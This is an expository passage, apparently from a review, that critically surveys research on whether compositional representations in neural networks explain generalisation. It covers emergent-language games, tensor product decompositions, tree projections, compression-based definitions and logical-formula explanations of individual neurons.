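Chaabouni and colleagues found signs that compositionality might be sufficient for good generalisation. Of the languages with a posdis above 0.5, 90% had a test accuracy above 80%. The figure was 50% for bosdis and 11% for topsim. But these percentages combine settings with very different numbers of inputs, and the number of inputs had a large effect on accuracy. If high posdis scores mostly occurred in settings with more inputs, those languages might have generalised well anyway.

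The link was much clearer when a new listener had to learn an existing language. Chaabouni and colleagues froze speakers from pairs that had generalised well and trained new listeners on their messages. For listeners of the original design, posdis had a rank correlation of 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with accuracy on new combinations. For a different kind of network, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.50. The original listener had trained with its speaker and could adapt to its peculiarities, whereas a new listener had to learn the code from examples.

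### Changing the code and keeping the listener

Correlations across trained pairs can't show whether the code itself caused the differences in generalisation. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, therefore replaced the speaker with handwritten codes. Each input had two attributes with 31 values each. The compositional code sent the two values unchanged. The entangled code sent their difference and their sum, as in the entangled language of Korbak and colleagues, with both taken modulo 31. Both codes used the same 961 messages, and in each code every message stood for exactly one input.

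Kharitonov and Baroni then trained listeners on three tasks, withholding a fifth of the inputs. The table gives the test accuracy of one type of listener, an LSTM.

| Task | Compositional code | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the two attributes | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Compute other combinations of the attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Compute the difference and the sum | 0.06 | 0.97 |

They conclude that there is nothing special about a compositional language considered independently of a particular task. The table can also be read as showing that a code has to be compositional with respect to the quantities the task requires. If those are the difference and the sum, the "entangled" code has one symbol for each, while the "compositional" code mixes them.

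The experiment is strong evidence that the code matters for the ordinary task of recovering the attributes. Accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.08 when only the assignment of messages to inputs changed, while the listeners and the set of messages stayed the same.

In a second experiment, the listener had to recover points on a plane. One code sent the two coordinates, and the other rotated the plane by 45 degrees first, so that each symbol depended equally on both coordinates. The listeners learned both codes about equally well. Posdis would rate the rotated code poorly, but apart from rounding it is still additive. The rotated point is

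$$\frac{x}{\sqrt2}(1, 1) + \frac{y}{\sqrt2}(-1, 1),$$

the sum of a vector that depends only on $x$ and one that depends only on $y$. If the symbols are treated as numbers, additive TRE would therefore be close to zero for both codes, in agreement with the listeners' performance.

### A harder test

Auersperger and Pecina (2022) objected in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* that randomly withheld combinations are too easy. With 100 values per attribute and 90% of the combinations in training, each value appears in about 90 training examples. They therefore limited the value 0 to three training examples, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and put all its other combinations in the hard test.

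They compared the networks of Chaabouni and colleagues with a design that had already succeeded on similar tests, running each 20 times.

| | Original design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary new combinations | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, hard test | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Posdis | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Topsim | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Bosdis | 0.67 | 0.11 |

No run with a low posdis or topsim did well on the hard test, while some runs with high scores failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient. Their claim that it is not sufficient is better supported than their claim that it is necessary. The new design changed both the messages and the networks' ability to use them, so it could have caused the high scores and the better generalisation separately. The networks that generalised better were also less compositional by bosdis.

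Their control experiment shows that the listener's design affects generalisation even when the messages are equally compositional. They trained listeners on handwritten messages that followed a perfectly regular rule. On the hard test, the original listener averaged 0.44 and the new one 1.00. Reducing the original listener from 500 to 100 units raised its score to 0.81.

The errors in the communication game also suggest that the hard test measures something besides combination. Networks usually replaced 0 with the same wrong value, whatever value it was paired with, and got the paired value right. They had failed to learn the word for 0, perhaps because they had seen it so rarely. Auersperger and Pecina anticipate this objection and answer that people can learn from so few examples.

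Conklin's distinction between regularity and compositionality is another possible reply, and *Information Structure in Mappings* adds that a system doesn't need to minimise variation to generalise. The language with the three positions fits this description. But if good generalisation is itself the evidence that an irregular language is compositional, we can no longer test whether compositionality helps generalisation.

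### Compositional representations that fail to generalise

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) assumed compositional representations and asked what a model can learn from them. They studied kernel models, which respond to a new input according to its similarity to the training examples and approximate some neural networks well. They called a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

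They proved that when inputs have two parts, such a model can respond to a new combination only by adding a value for each part. It therefore cannot generalise correctly on some tasks. Suppose the correct answer is +1 for a red circle and a blue square, and −1 for a red square and a blue circle. A model that has to infer the answer for the blue square from the other three gets (−1) + (−1) − 1 = −3, which has the wrong sign. The model fails even if it represents colour and shape perfectly, because the answer depends on how the two are combined.

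Even when the task is additive, a model can go wrong by partly memorising its training examples, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak. Suppose the correct answers are 2 for the red circle, 0 for the red square and 0 for the blue circle, so the blue square should be −2. Let identical objects have a similarity of 1 and objects with nothing in common a similarity of 0. If objects that share one part have a similarity of 0.5, the representation is exactly additive and the kernel model predicts −2. If that similarity is 0.4, the model predicts only −0.94, because it has partly memorised the answers for individual objects. An additive model still explains 91% of the variance in this representation, so a representation can have a fairly good TRE and still lead to a large error on new combinations.

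A model can also show shortcut bias, meaning that it relies on accidental correlations in its training data. Several kinds of deep network, including vision transformers, behaved as predicted. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds that conditions on the representation are not enough to guarantee generalisation, and that the model's computations must also have the same structure as the task.

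### Necessary, sufficient or a shared cause

These results show that compositional representations are not sufficient for generalisation on their own. The same regular messages produced very different results with different listeners, and a code that suited one task was useless for another. Compositional representations can still be sufficient under narrower conditions. If the representation is exactly additive, the task is additive and the output is linear, a model will generalise perfectly once it has seen enough combinations to determine what each part contributes.

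Whether generalisation requires compositional representations depends on what counts as compositional. Messages need some regularity, because no listener could decode an arbitrary message for a new combination. But the regularity doesn't have to be one that posdis or topsim detects, as the languages studied by Chaabouni and colleagues show. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a stronger requirement, that the representation must contain exactly the information in the factors that generated the data and preserve their structure. The communication games don't establish this hypothesis.

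A shared cause is harder to rule out, and recent work has added candidates. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that the accuracy of vision models fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations in basic settings. Generalisation improved when the training data contained more varied concepts, even when the dataset stayed the same size. This variety might also make representations more compositional. Training methods can also affect both compositionality and generalisation. Carmeli and colleagues first trained networks to break images into basic concepts and then to describe new images with those concepts, which sometimes worked without further training. This procedure teaches the networks a code and gives them practice in using it.

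*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* shows that compositionality can increase without improving performance. Its full method improved both topsim and image reconstruction on datasets with withheld combinations. But one of its components, which trains each new speaker to reproduce only the listener's final output, increased compositionality while slightly reducing reconstruction accuracy.

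To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the representation while keeping the training data and the rest of the network the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They approximated the internal vectors of large language models with tensor product representations, Smolensky's method of binding parts to roles. They then edited these parts and roles in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 98% of the time the model behaved as if an adjective had moved from the object of a sentence to the subject. This shows that the model uses the structure, but not that the structure is what allows it to handle new combinations.

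In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. The decoder's accuracy was 0.71 with the model's own vectors and 0.96 with compositional approximations of them. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model's vectors are approximately symbolic and that the decoder relies on this structure. However, the approximations are built from the correct words and their positions, so they may also restore information that the original vectors had lost.

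A more decisive experiment would avoid this problem by comparing two vectors for each withheld combination: the average of the network's own vectors for many examples of, say, a blue square, and the additive prediction from a model fitted only to the training combinations. Both are built with knowledge of the correct label, and they differ only by the interaction. The researcher would pass both to the network's later layers, along with a control made by moving the average the same distance in a random direction. If the additive vector produced more accurate answers than the average and the control did not, the interaction was harming generalisation. If all three produced equally accurate answers, the later layers were not using the interaction, and a correlation between TRE and generalisation would more likely come from a shared cause. If the additive vector did worse than both, the network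 was relying on the part of its representation that TRE counts as error. Because the later layers have adapted to the original vectors, the researcher should also repeat the comparison with newly trained layers, as Chaabouni and colleagues did with new listeners.

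## Can the parts and the combining rule be found rather than supplied?

TRE needs a derivation for every input, and the researcher has to supply it. When the error is high, the network's representations may have no parts, or they may have parts that the researcher didn't think of. The switching code described earlier writes "ac" for a red circle, "ad" for a red square, "bd" for a blue circle and "bc" for a blue square. Addition fits this code badly if the parts are colour and shape. It fits without error if shape is replaced by an odder attribute, which has one value for red circles and blue squares and another for red squares and blue circles, because the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the new attribute.

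Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), including Andreas himself, object in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* that Andreas's method requires the researcher to commit to a theory of syntax, because the derivation of a sentence is normally its syntax tree. A network that builds its vectors along trees other than the ones the researcher chose will then look non-compositional.

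Parts and combining rules can be found by searching for ones that fit, but the search must be restricted. An unrestricted search always finds a fit, just as an unrestricted composition function can always be made to fit. A good fit is therefore more informative when the restriction is stricter.

### Comparing several sets of roles

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, took single digits and words as the parts and compared several hypotheses about how a network records their positions. They used Smolensky's tensor products, which bind each part, or filler, to a role. Their tensor product decomposition network approximates the vector for a sequence as

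$$\hat v = M \, \text{flatten}\Big(\sum_i r_i \otimes f_i\Big).$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ is the vector for its role. The product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of numbers. "Flatten" turns that grid into one long vector, and $M$ is a matrix. The researcher chooses a set of roles, and training finds the filler vectors, role vectors and $M$ that together best approximate the network's own vectors.

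They tried six sets of roles. In the sequence 5, 2, 4, the role of the digit 5 can be "first", "third from the end", or both at once (the bidirectional scheme). It can also be the digit's neighbours (the start of the sequence and a 2) or its position in a tree. In the simplest scheme, a bag of words, every digit has the same role, so order makes no difference.

They tested these schemes on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. An encoder converted a sequence of up to six digits into a vector, and a decoder produced an output from that vector. After fitting a scheme, they replaced the encoder with the fitted approximation, left the decoder unchanged and measured how often the output was still correct. This accuracy is more informative than the distance between the original and approximated vectors, because it isn't affected by errors that make no difference to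 the decoder. The table gives the results for four tasks, averaged over five runs. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends.

| Task | From left | From right | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
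| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The bidirectional scheme should never do much worse than the left-to-right scheme, because giving the same vector to all roles with the same position from the left makes the two equivalent. But the number of roles doesn't explain the results. Sequences of up to six digits need only 21 bidirectional roles, while the neighbour scheme has up to 121 and still reached only 0.28 on copying.

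The 0.89 for tree roles on the sorting network is no evidence that the network uses trees, because any scheme can imitate a bag of words by giving all its roles the same vector. The simplest scheme that fits is the best guide. Here that is the bag of words, which makes sense because sorting doesn't depend on the original order.

A good fit also doesn't show that the network represents a filler such as 5 in a similar way in different places. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, $M$ can give every binding its own arbitrary vector. The model is then an additive one whose primitives are items like "5 in second place".

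McCoy and colleagues also tested networks with other architectures. Only tree roles fitted a network whose encoder and decoder were both tree-shaped. No scheme fitted a network that read and wrote in both directions, though this network copied only 83% of sequences correctly. The researchers could not tell whether it used roles they hadn't tried, some structure other than a tensor product, or no reliable method. So comparing six schemes reduces TRE's original ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

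The results for real sentences were weaker. McCoy and colleagues took four sentence encoders published between 2013 and 2017, trained classifiers on their vectors, and checked how often the classifiers gave the same answer for the approximations as for the original vectors. On sentiment, paraphrase and similarity tasks, a bag of words did about as well as any other scheme. On a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, tree roles did better for the two tree-shaped encoders, with 0.67 against 0.49 for one and 0.76 against 0.58 for the other. They call such improvements "rather modest", which seems to understate them. For Skip-thought, another of the encoders, every scheme scored 0.36 or 0.37 on this task, which is close to what unrelated guesses would give with three possible answers.

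Another test used analogies, which need no fitting. The equation "I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know" holds if each word's role is its position counted from the left, but not if the position is counted from the right. For all four encoders, the analogies that should hold for a bag of words had larger errors than those that should hold for bidirectional roles. The encoders therefore kept some information about word order, even though a bag of words reproduced much of their behaviour.

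### Learning the roles

Role learning networks, which Soulos, McCoy, Linzen and Smolensky introduced in 2020, remove the need to list the candidate schemes. A second recurrent network reads the sequence and assigns a role to each item, and training adjusts these assignments together with the filler and role vectors. Soulos and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. With the learned roles, the method closely approximated the encoder's vectors. When the researchers replaced one binding in those vectors with another, the network's output changed as their analysis predicted. Unlike a low reconstruction error alone, this result is evidence that the network uses the structure.

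The method still assumes that the fillers are single words and that the bindings are summed. It also introduces a new way to overfit. The network that assigns roles sees the sequence, so with unlimited roles it could give each sentence its own set. Each word would then have a separate vector in every sentence, and the sum could match any representation. A good fit is therefore informative only because the number of roles is limited.

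### Searching for the tree

Murty and colleagues let the tree itself vary. Their method relies on the fact that any network that builds sentences strictly from the bottom up gives a phrase the same vector in every sentence that contains it. Such a network finishes the vector for "red apples", for example, before combining it with anything else.

For each span $p$ (a stretch of consecutive words) in a sentence $S$, they compute two vectors with a transformer. The vector $v_p^S$ is the sum of the final-layer vectors of the span's words when the transformer reads the whole sentence. The vector $\tilde v_p$ is the same sum when they block attention to words outside the span. The cosine distance between the two,

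$$\text{SCI}(S, p) = d(v_p^S, \tilde v_p),$$

is the span contextual invariance, although a *lower* value means that context matters less. The best tree, called the tree projection, is the one whose spans have the lowest total.

"Red apples fell" has two binary trees, one that groups "red apples" and one that groups "apples fell". Suppose the distance is 0.1 for "red apples" and 0.5 for "apples fell". All the other spans occur in both trees, so the tree with "red apples" has the lower total and the method chooses it. The tree score is the average total over all trees minus the total for the chosen tree, here $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. The comparison with the average is needed because a network that ignores context has a distance of zero for every span. Every tree then fits it perfectly, but its tree score is zero.

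Murty and colleagues prove that the total SCI for the best trees is an upper bound on the error of the best tree-structured model. The proof uses a tree-structured network that outputs exactly $\tilde v_p$ for every span. Its error is the total SCI, so the best such network can't do worse. If $\tilde v_p$ also minimizes the total distance to all the contextual vectors of the span, the bound is exact. They report that this holds approximately in practice.

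The imagined network can have as many parameters as it needs, so its composition function can be a lookup table. An idiom like "kick the bucket" could have a vector unrelated to those of its words and still count as perfectly tree-like, as long as the vector was the same in every sentence. Tree projections therefore test whether phrase vectors are independent of context, not whether a simple rule builds them from their parts. TRE is informative because it restricts the composition function. Murty and colleagues dropped that restriction, which is why their search over trees works.

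The experiments used eight small transformer encoders trained on three datasets: sentences to translate into logical formulas (COGS), nested instructions for rearranging lists (M-PCFGSET), and questions about US geography (GeoQuery). The tree score rose during training for seven of the eight encoders. For all six encoders trained on the first two datasets, the trees also became more like the correct syntax trees. On the list instructions, the trees were more accurate than those from a probe trained on the correct answers.

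The rising tree score is weaker evidence than the trees' growing agreement with the correct syntax. The score is a difference between raw distances, so it would double if all the distances doubled, and training may raise it just by spreading the vectors out. Agreement with the correct syntax doesn't have this problem, but the search for the trees was not entirely unsupervised. Blocking attention only after a certain layer often gave better trees, and Murty and colleagues chose that layer by comparing the trees with the correct ones. When the block starts after the first layers, $\tilde v_p$ also depends on the rest of the sentence, so the theorem no longer strictly applies.

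Murty and colleagues ran a separate test that supports the induced trees. They added noise to one word's input vector and measured the effect on another word at a fixed distance. In six of the eight encoders, the effect was larger when both words were in the same constituent of the induced tree. Sharing a constituent made little difference when the trees were random. The induced structure also depended on the training task. When encoders learned to fill in missing words instead, none of the trees moved closer to the correct syntax. Murty and colleagues suggest that the small amount of data may be responsible.

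On COGS and GeoQuery, the tree score and the agreement with correct syntax predicted accuracy on new combinations better than ordinary test accuracy did. On M-PCFGSET, ordinary test accuracy already predicted it perfectly. The comparison used many checkpoints from five training runs per dataset, so some of the correlation could come from the measures and accuracy both improving as training continues.

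### Letting compression choose the parts

In their 2024 theory, Elmoznino and colleagues leave both the parts and the rule open and restrict their total complexity. Let $K(x)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, and let $K(x \mid y)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$. Let $Z$ be a table of a network's vectors for many inputs. They assume that the shortest program for $Z$ first writes a string of symbols for each input and then translates these strings into vectors. If $W$ is the list of strings, which they call sentences, the compositionality of $Z$ is

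$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)} = \frac{K(p_w) + K(W \mid p_w) + K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}{K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}.$$

The four terms are the costs of the different parts of the program:

- $K(p_w)$ is the cost of describing the language, meaning how probable each sentence is.
- $K(W \mid p_w)$ is the cost of writing the sentences themselves, using short codes for probable ones.
- $K(f)$ is the cost of the semantics, the function $f$ that turns a sentence into a vector.
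- $K(Z \mid W, f)$ is the cost of correcting the errors that $f$ leaves.

$W$, $p_w$ and $f$ are chosen to make the whole program as short as possible, not supplied by the researcher, so the symbols needn't correspond to colours, shapes or anything else with a name.

Suppose a network represents objects with three attributes of ten values each, and each vector takes 1,000 bits to write down. There are 1,000 possible objects, so naming one takes about 10 bits, and naming the objects in 10,000 random observations takes about 100,000 bits. If the vectors are arbitrary, $f$ must be a lookup table with 1,000 entries. If they are additive, $f$ needs only 30 entries, one per attribute value, and a short instruction to add them. The lengths in bits, excluding that instruction and the description of the language, are as follows.

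| | Arbitrary vectors | Additive vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Semantics | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Errors | 0 | 0 |
| $C(Z)$ | 1.1 | 4.3 |

The gap widens quickly with more attributes. A lookup table for sentences of $M$ symbols from a vocabulary of size $V$ needs $V^M$ entries, while a rule that gives each symbol its own vector needs only about $V$.

The definition also gives a collapsed representation the lowest possible score. A network that gives every input the same vector needs no sentences to tell its outputs apart, so the numerator and denominator are equal and $C(Z)$ is 1.

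However, the score depends on the number of observations. In the example, 100,000 observations would raise the score of the additive vectors from 4.3 to about 34, though the code is the same. If each vector also contains 20 bits of detail that $f$ can't predict, the scores of the two codes converge as the sample grows. With 10,000 observations, the arbitrary code scores 1.08 and the additive one 1.43. With ten million, both score about 1.50, because the description length of $f$ stays fixed while the other description lengths keep growing. Scores are therefore comparable only for samples of the same size, and a very large sample can hide the difference between a lookup table and a rule.

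No algorithm can compute $C(Z)$ exactly. One can run every short program in turn and keep the shortest that has printed $Z$ so far, but a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can tell whether it will eventually print $Z$ or run forever. The search can therefore improve the estimate, but it cannot show that it has found the shortest program. The value also depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes $K$ by at most a constant, but the constant can matter when the whole semantics takes only 30,000 bits.

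Elmoznino and colleagues suggest estimating $C(Z)$ by training a network to compress the vectors into discrete symbols and rebuild them, but they did not try it. They computed $C(Z)$ only for artificial representations whose generating programs they knew. For these, $C(Z)$ rose with sentence length, as they thought it should, while topographic similarity fell. This confirms that the formula matches their intuitions, but not that anyone can use it to find the parts of a trained network.

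For real systems, they measured a version that takes the sentences as given, so they still had to supply the parts. They estimated $K(Z \mid W)$ by prequential coding, in which a neural network predicts each vector from its sentence after training on the earlier pairs. The worse the prediction, the more bits it takes to encode the vector. If the semantics is simple, the network learns it from a few examples and the number of bits per vector soon drops. If it is a lookup table, the earlier pairs don't help the network predict the vector for a new sentence. The estimate is the total number of bits, so "simple" effectively means easy for that network to learn.

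They applied this version to the messages of networks that had learned to communicate. Ordinary training gave a score of 1, which means the prediction network found nothing in the messages that improved its predictions. The score was higher when new networks repeatedly learned from the previous generation's messages. They also found similar scores for image captions in English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese. But the captions in the other four languages were machine-translated from English, and a single multilingual model produced the vectors used as the captions' "meanings", so the similarity may partly reflect those tools.

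### Structure that appears only in the whole

Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, start from the data and don't assume that it consists of sentences and their meanings. They split the shortest description of an object $x$ into a model $m_x$, which contains its regularities, and the remaining details. For a computer program, the model is like a library of reusable functions, and the details are the code that calls them. If $x$ consists of two pieces $a$ and $b$, with models $m_a$ and $m_b$, its novel compositional structure is

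$$K(m_x \mid m_a, m_b),$$

the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole for someone who already has the models of the pieces.

In this example, both halves of a program contain the same incompressible 100-bit block of code. Defining a function for the block takes 110 bits, and each call takes 5. The table lists the resulting sizes in bits, ignoring the rest of the program.

| | Block once in each half | Block twice in each half |
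|---|---|---|
| One half without a function | 100 | 200 |
| One half with a function | 115 | 120 |
| Whole program with a function | 120 | 130 |
| Saved by joining the halves | 80 | 110 |
| Novel structure | 110 | 0 |

If the block occurs once in each half, a function is worth defining only in the whole program. That function is new, so the novel structure is 110 bits. If the block occurs twice in each half, both halves already have the function. Joining them saves even more space, because the program needs only one copy of the function, but it adds no new structure.

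The saving in the table is the algorithmic mutual information,

$$I(a : b) = K(a) + K(b) - K(x).$$

The paper's main theorem is that novel structure implies positive mutual information, but not the other way round. One can always compress the two pieces separately, so the best description of the whole is never longer than their separate descriptions combined. The theorem assumes that these two lengths differ when the whole has a new model, so the description of the whole must then be shorter. The right-hand column of the table is a counterexample to the converse. Elmoznino and colleagues call the proof an idealised argument, because it ignores small overheads such as marking where one piece ends.

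This definition doesn't replace TRE, because its pieces are portions of the data rather than parts of a meaning. If a researcher divides a very large sample from the 1,000 objects with additive vectors into two random halves, each half is enough to learn all 30 attribute vectors, so the two halves and the whole have the same model. Joining the halves adds no novel structure, although the code is perfectly compositional in Andreas's sense. The structure would appear only at smaller scales, where there are first enough observations to justify the 30 vectors. The result therefore depends on how the researcher divides the data. The 2026 paper leaves the right division as an open problem, but conjectures that it is the one with the greatest total novel structure.

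Their experiments generate objects and don't analyse trained networks. In one, they evolved strings of 128 symbols and estimated the model of each string with a grammar, a set of replacement rules such as A → 01 and B → AA. They selected some populations for more novel structure at every scale and others for a larger model overall. Over ten runs, selection for novel structure produced grammars with fewer and shorter rules but more levels of nesting. This result shows that the two goals differ, but it is only partly independent evidence for the definition, because a closely related grammar-fitting program produced both the scores that guided evolution and the grammars compared afterwards.

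In the other experiment, the researchers evolved small networks that draw images. Over three runs, both goals produced networks of similar size, but selecting for novel structure led to more reuse of intermediate features. The images also looked more unified, with repeated shapes and colours, although the researchers concede that a hierarchy of features is hard to identify by eye.

### What a search has to assume

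Supplying the parts has the advantage of making the hypothesis definite. If a researcher chooses colour and shape before looking at the network, a high TRE counts against the claim that the network adds colour and shape vectors. When the method also searches for the parts, a bad score may mean only that the search failed. Murty and colleagues' parser splits sentences greedily and can miss the best tree, and the grammar program can't detect regularities that aren't repeated strings. The parts that sparse autoencoders find depend on their training settings.

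The 2024 and 2026 theories need a description language instead of named parts. In practice, that language is a particular neural network or compressor. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that they don't know how much their scores would change with a different compressor. The 2024 theory also assumes that the parts are discrete, so it gives a low score to a representation that varies smoothly, for example with the angle of an object, even if the variation follows a simple rule.

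A researcher can test a search method on hand-built networks whose parts are known, and rerun it with shuffled inputs to see how much structure it finds by chance. The parts it finds can then serve as the derivations in an ordinary TRE test, with a fixed composition function and combinations that the search never saw. Testing the switching code this way would require more than four objects. With ten colours and ten shapes, the search might use 80 of the 100 combinations to find an attribute that replaces shape. That attribute would need a definition that also applies to the other 20, and if it predicted their vectors well, it would be hard to argue that it was invented to fit the data.

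## Can a single neuron be described as a logical combination of concepts?

TRE and the other measures described so far apply to whole representations, such as the vector for a red circle or a message that describes one. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked at one neuron at a time. A neuron outputs only one number for each input (or for each position in an image), so there is no vector to divide into "red" and "circle". Instead, they built a description of the neuron as a logical form, a formula that joins labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The description is good if the neuron is active on the inputs that satisfy the formula and inactive on the rest.

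A logical formula such as "water OR river" is compositional in Montague's sense, because whether a pixel satisfies it depends only on whether the pixel satisfies "water" and whether it satisfies "river". This is true whatever the neuron does. A close match between the formula and the neuron's activity doesn't show that earlier layers detect water and rivers separately and then combine them.

### One concept per neuron

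*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) had already given a way to label each neuron with a single concept. It studied convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. Each neuron in such a network produces a map of activations showing how strongly it responds at each position.

To label the neurons, they assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with more than a thousand concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

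For each neuron, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that its activations exceed only 0.5% of the time. They enlarged its activation maps to the size of the images, and the pixels above the threshold formed the neuron's mask. The pixels labeled with a concept formed that concept's mask. They scored each neuron against each concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one, counted over all the images. Each neuron was labeled with its best-scoring concept, and counted as a detector for that concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

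People agreed with many of these labels. The researchers showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each neuron in AlexNet, an early image network. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written labels in the last convolutional layer. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden's colours and textures describe few of the patterns these neurons detect.

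In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons at all. They randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced its 256 neurons with 256 mixtures of them. A rotation loses no information, since a later layer can undo it, but the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons. At least in this network, single neurons match human concepts much better than random directions do.

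### From labels to formulas

A single label can still be misleading. In the network that Mu and Andreas studied, the best label for neuron 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts reaches 0.17. It includes bullrings, pitches, baseball stadiums, tennis courts and several similar places, and excludes football fields and railings. The neuron seems to respond to sports fields in general, for which Broden has no label.

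Mu and Andreas kept the thresholds and masks of Network Dissection and changed only what the neuron's mask is compared with. Let $M_n(x)$ be 1 if neuron $n$ is above its threshold at pixel $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $L(x)$ be 1 if the pixel satisfies the formula $L$. The score is

$$\text{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big(M_n(x) \wedge L(x)\big)}{\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big(M_n(x) \vee L(x)\big)},$$

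where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for every pixel at which the condition holds.

They had 1,105 concepts to choose from. If each new concept can be added with OR, AND or AND NOT, there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula with three different concepts, far too many to check for every neuron. They therefore used beam search, which starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each one with every operator and concept, and keeps the ten best results. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. Each step requires only about 33,000 comparisons, but the search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) found that 10–40% of the results were not optimal when the concepts overlapped.

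For example, suppose a neuron fires (has an activation above the threshold) on 100 pixels. Water covers 80 pixels, and the neuron fires on 50 of them. River covers 40 other pixels, and the neuron fires on 30 of them. Of the 120 pixels of water or river, 30 are blue, and the neuron fires on only 5 of those.

| Formula | Pixels in formula | Shared with neuron | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
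| Water | 80 | 50 | 130 | 0.38 |
| Water OR river | 120 | 80 | 140 | 0.57 |
| (Water OR river) AND NOT blue | 90 | 75 | 115 | 0.65 |

Adding "river" improves the match because it covers 30 more pixels where the neuron is active and only 10 more where it is inactive. Excluding "blue" removes 25 pixels where the neuron is inactive and only 5 where it is active.

### Formulas for a scene classifier

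Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The mean IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas brought little further improvement.

Even the higher figure is low. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, repeated the experiment with formulas of up to three concepts and obtained a mean IoU of 0.08. On average, the formula covered only 15% of the pixels on which the neuron fired, and the neuron fired on 18% of the pixels that matched the formula.

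Mu and Andreas suggest that the unexplained part could be noise, mistakes by the neuron or concepts missing from Broden. The fixed threshold also limits the score, because it makes each neuron fire on only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if the neuron fires only on that concept.

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by hand, looking at each neuron's formula and the images that activated it. They judged that 88 neurons (69%) fired for a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The table gives an example of each kind, with formulas of three concepts.

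| What the concepts have in common | Neurons | Example | What the neuron seems to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related meanings | 50 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | Fields of plants |
| Only a similar appearance | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape | Vertical rails |
| One narrows down another | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | Water that isn't blue |
| Nothing obvious | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book | Bookcases and fire stations |

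The vertical rails example shows how much of the interpretation comes from the person looking at the images. Broden has no label for rails, so the search lists things that have them, and a reader who saw only the formula would be unlikely to guess the connection. The search can also discard a simpler description because a longer one scores higher. The best single label for neuron 32 is "red", with an IoU of 0.045, but "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring" scores 0.058. Mu and Andreas still interpret the neuron as a detector of red things.

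Mu and Andreas's classification also involves some judgement. Neurons 3 and 17 have very similar formulas, "auditorium OR movie theater OR indoor theater" and "auditorium OR conference center OR movie theater". They classify neuron 3 as a detector of screens, whose concepts are related in meaning, and neuron 17 as a detector of flat areas, whose concepts only look similar. Most later methods avoid a fixed list of concepts. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) lists four methods after Mu and Andreas's. Three of them describe neurons in free text, which allows descriptions like "vertical rails", while the fourth, INVERT, still builds logical formulas.

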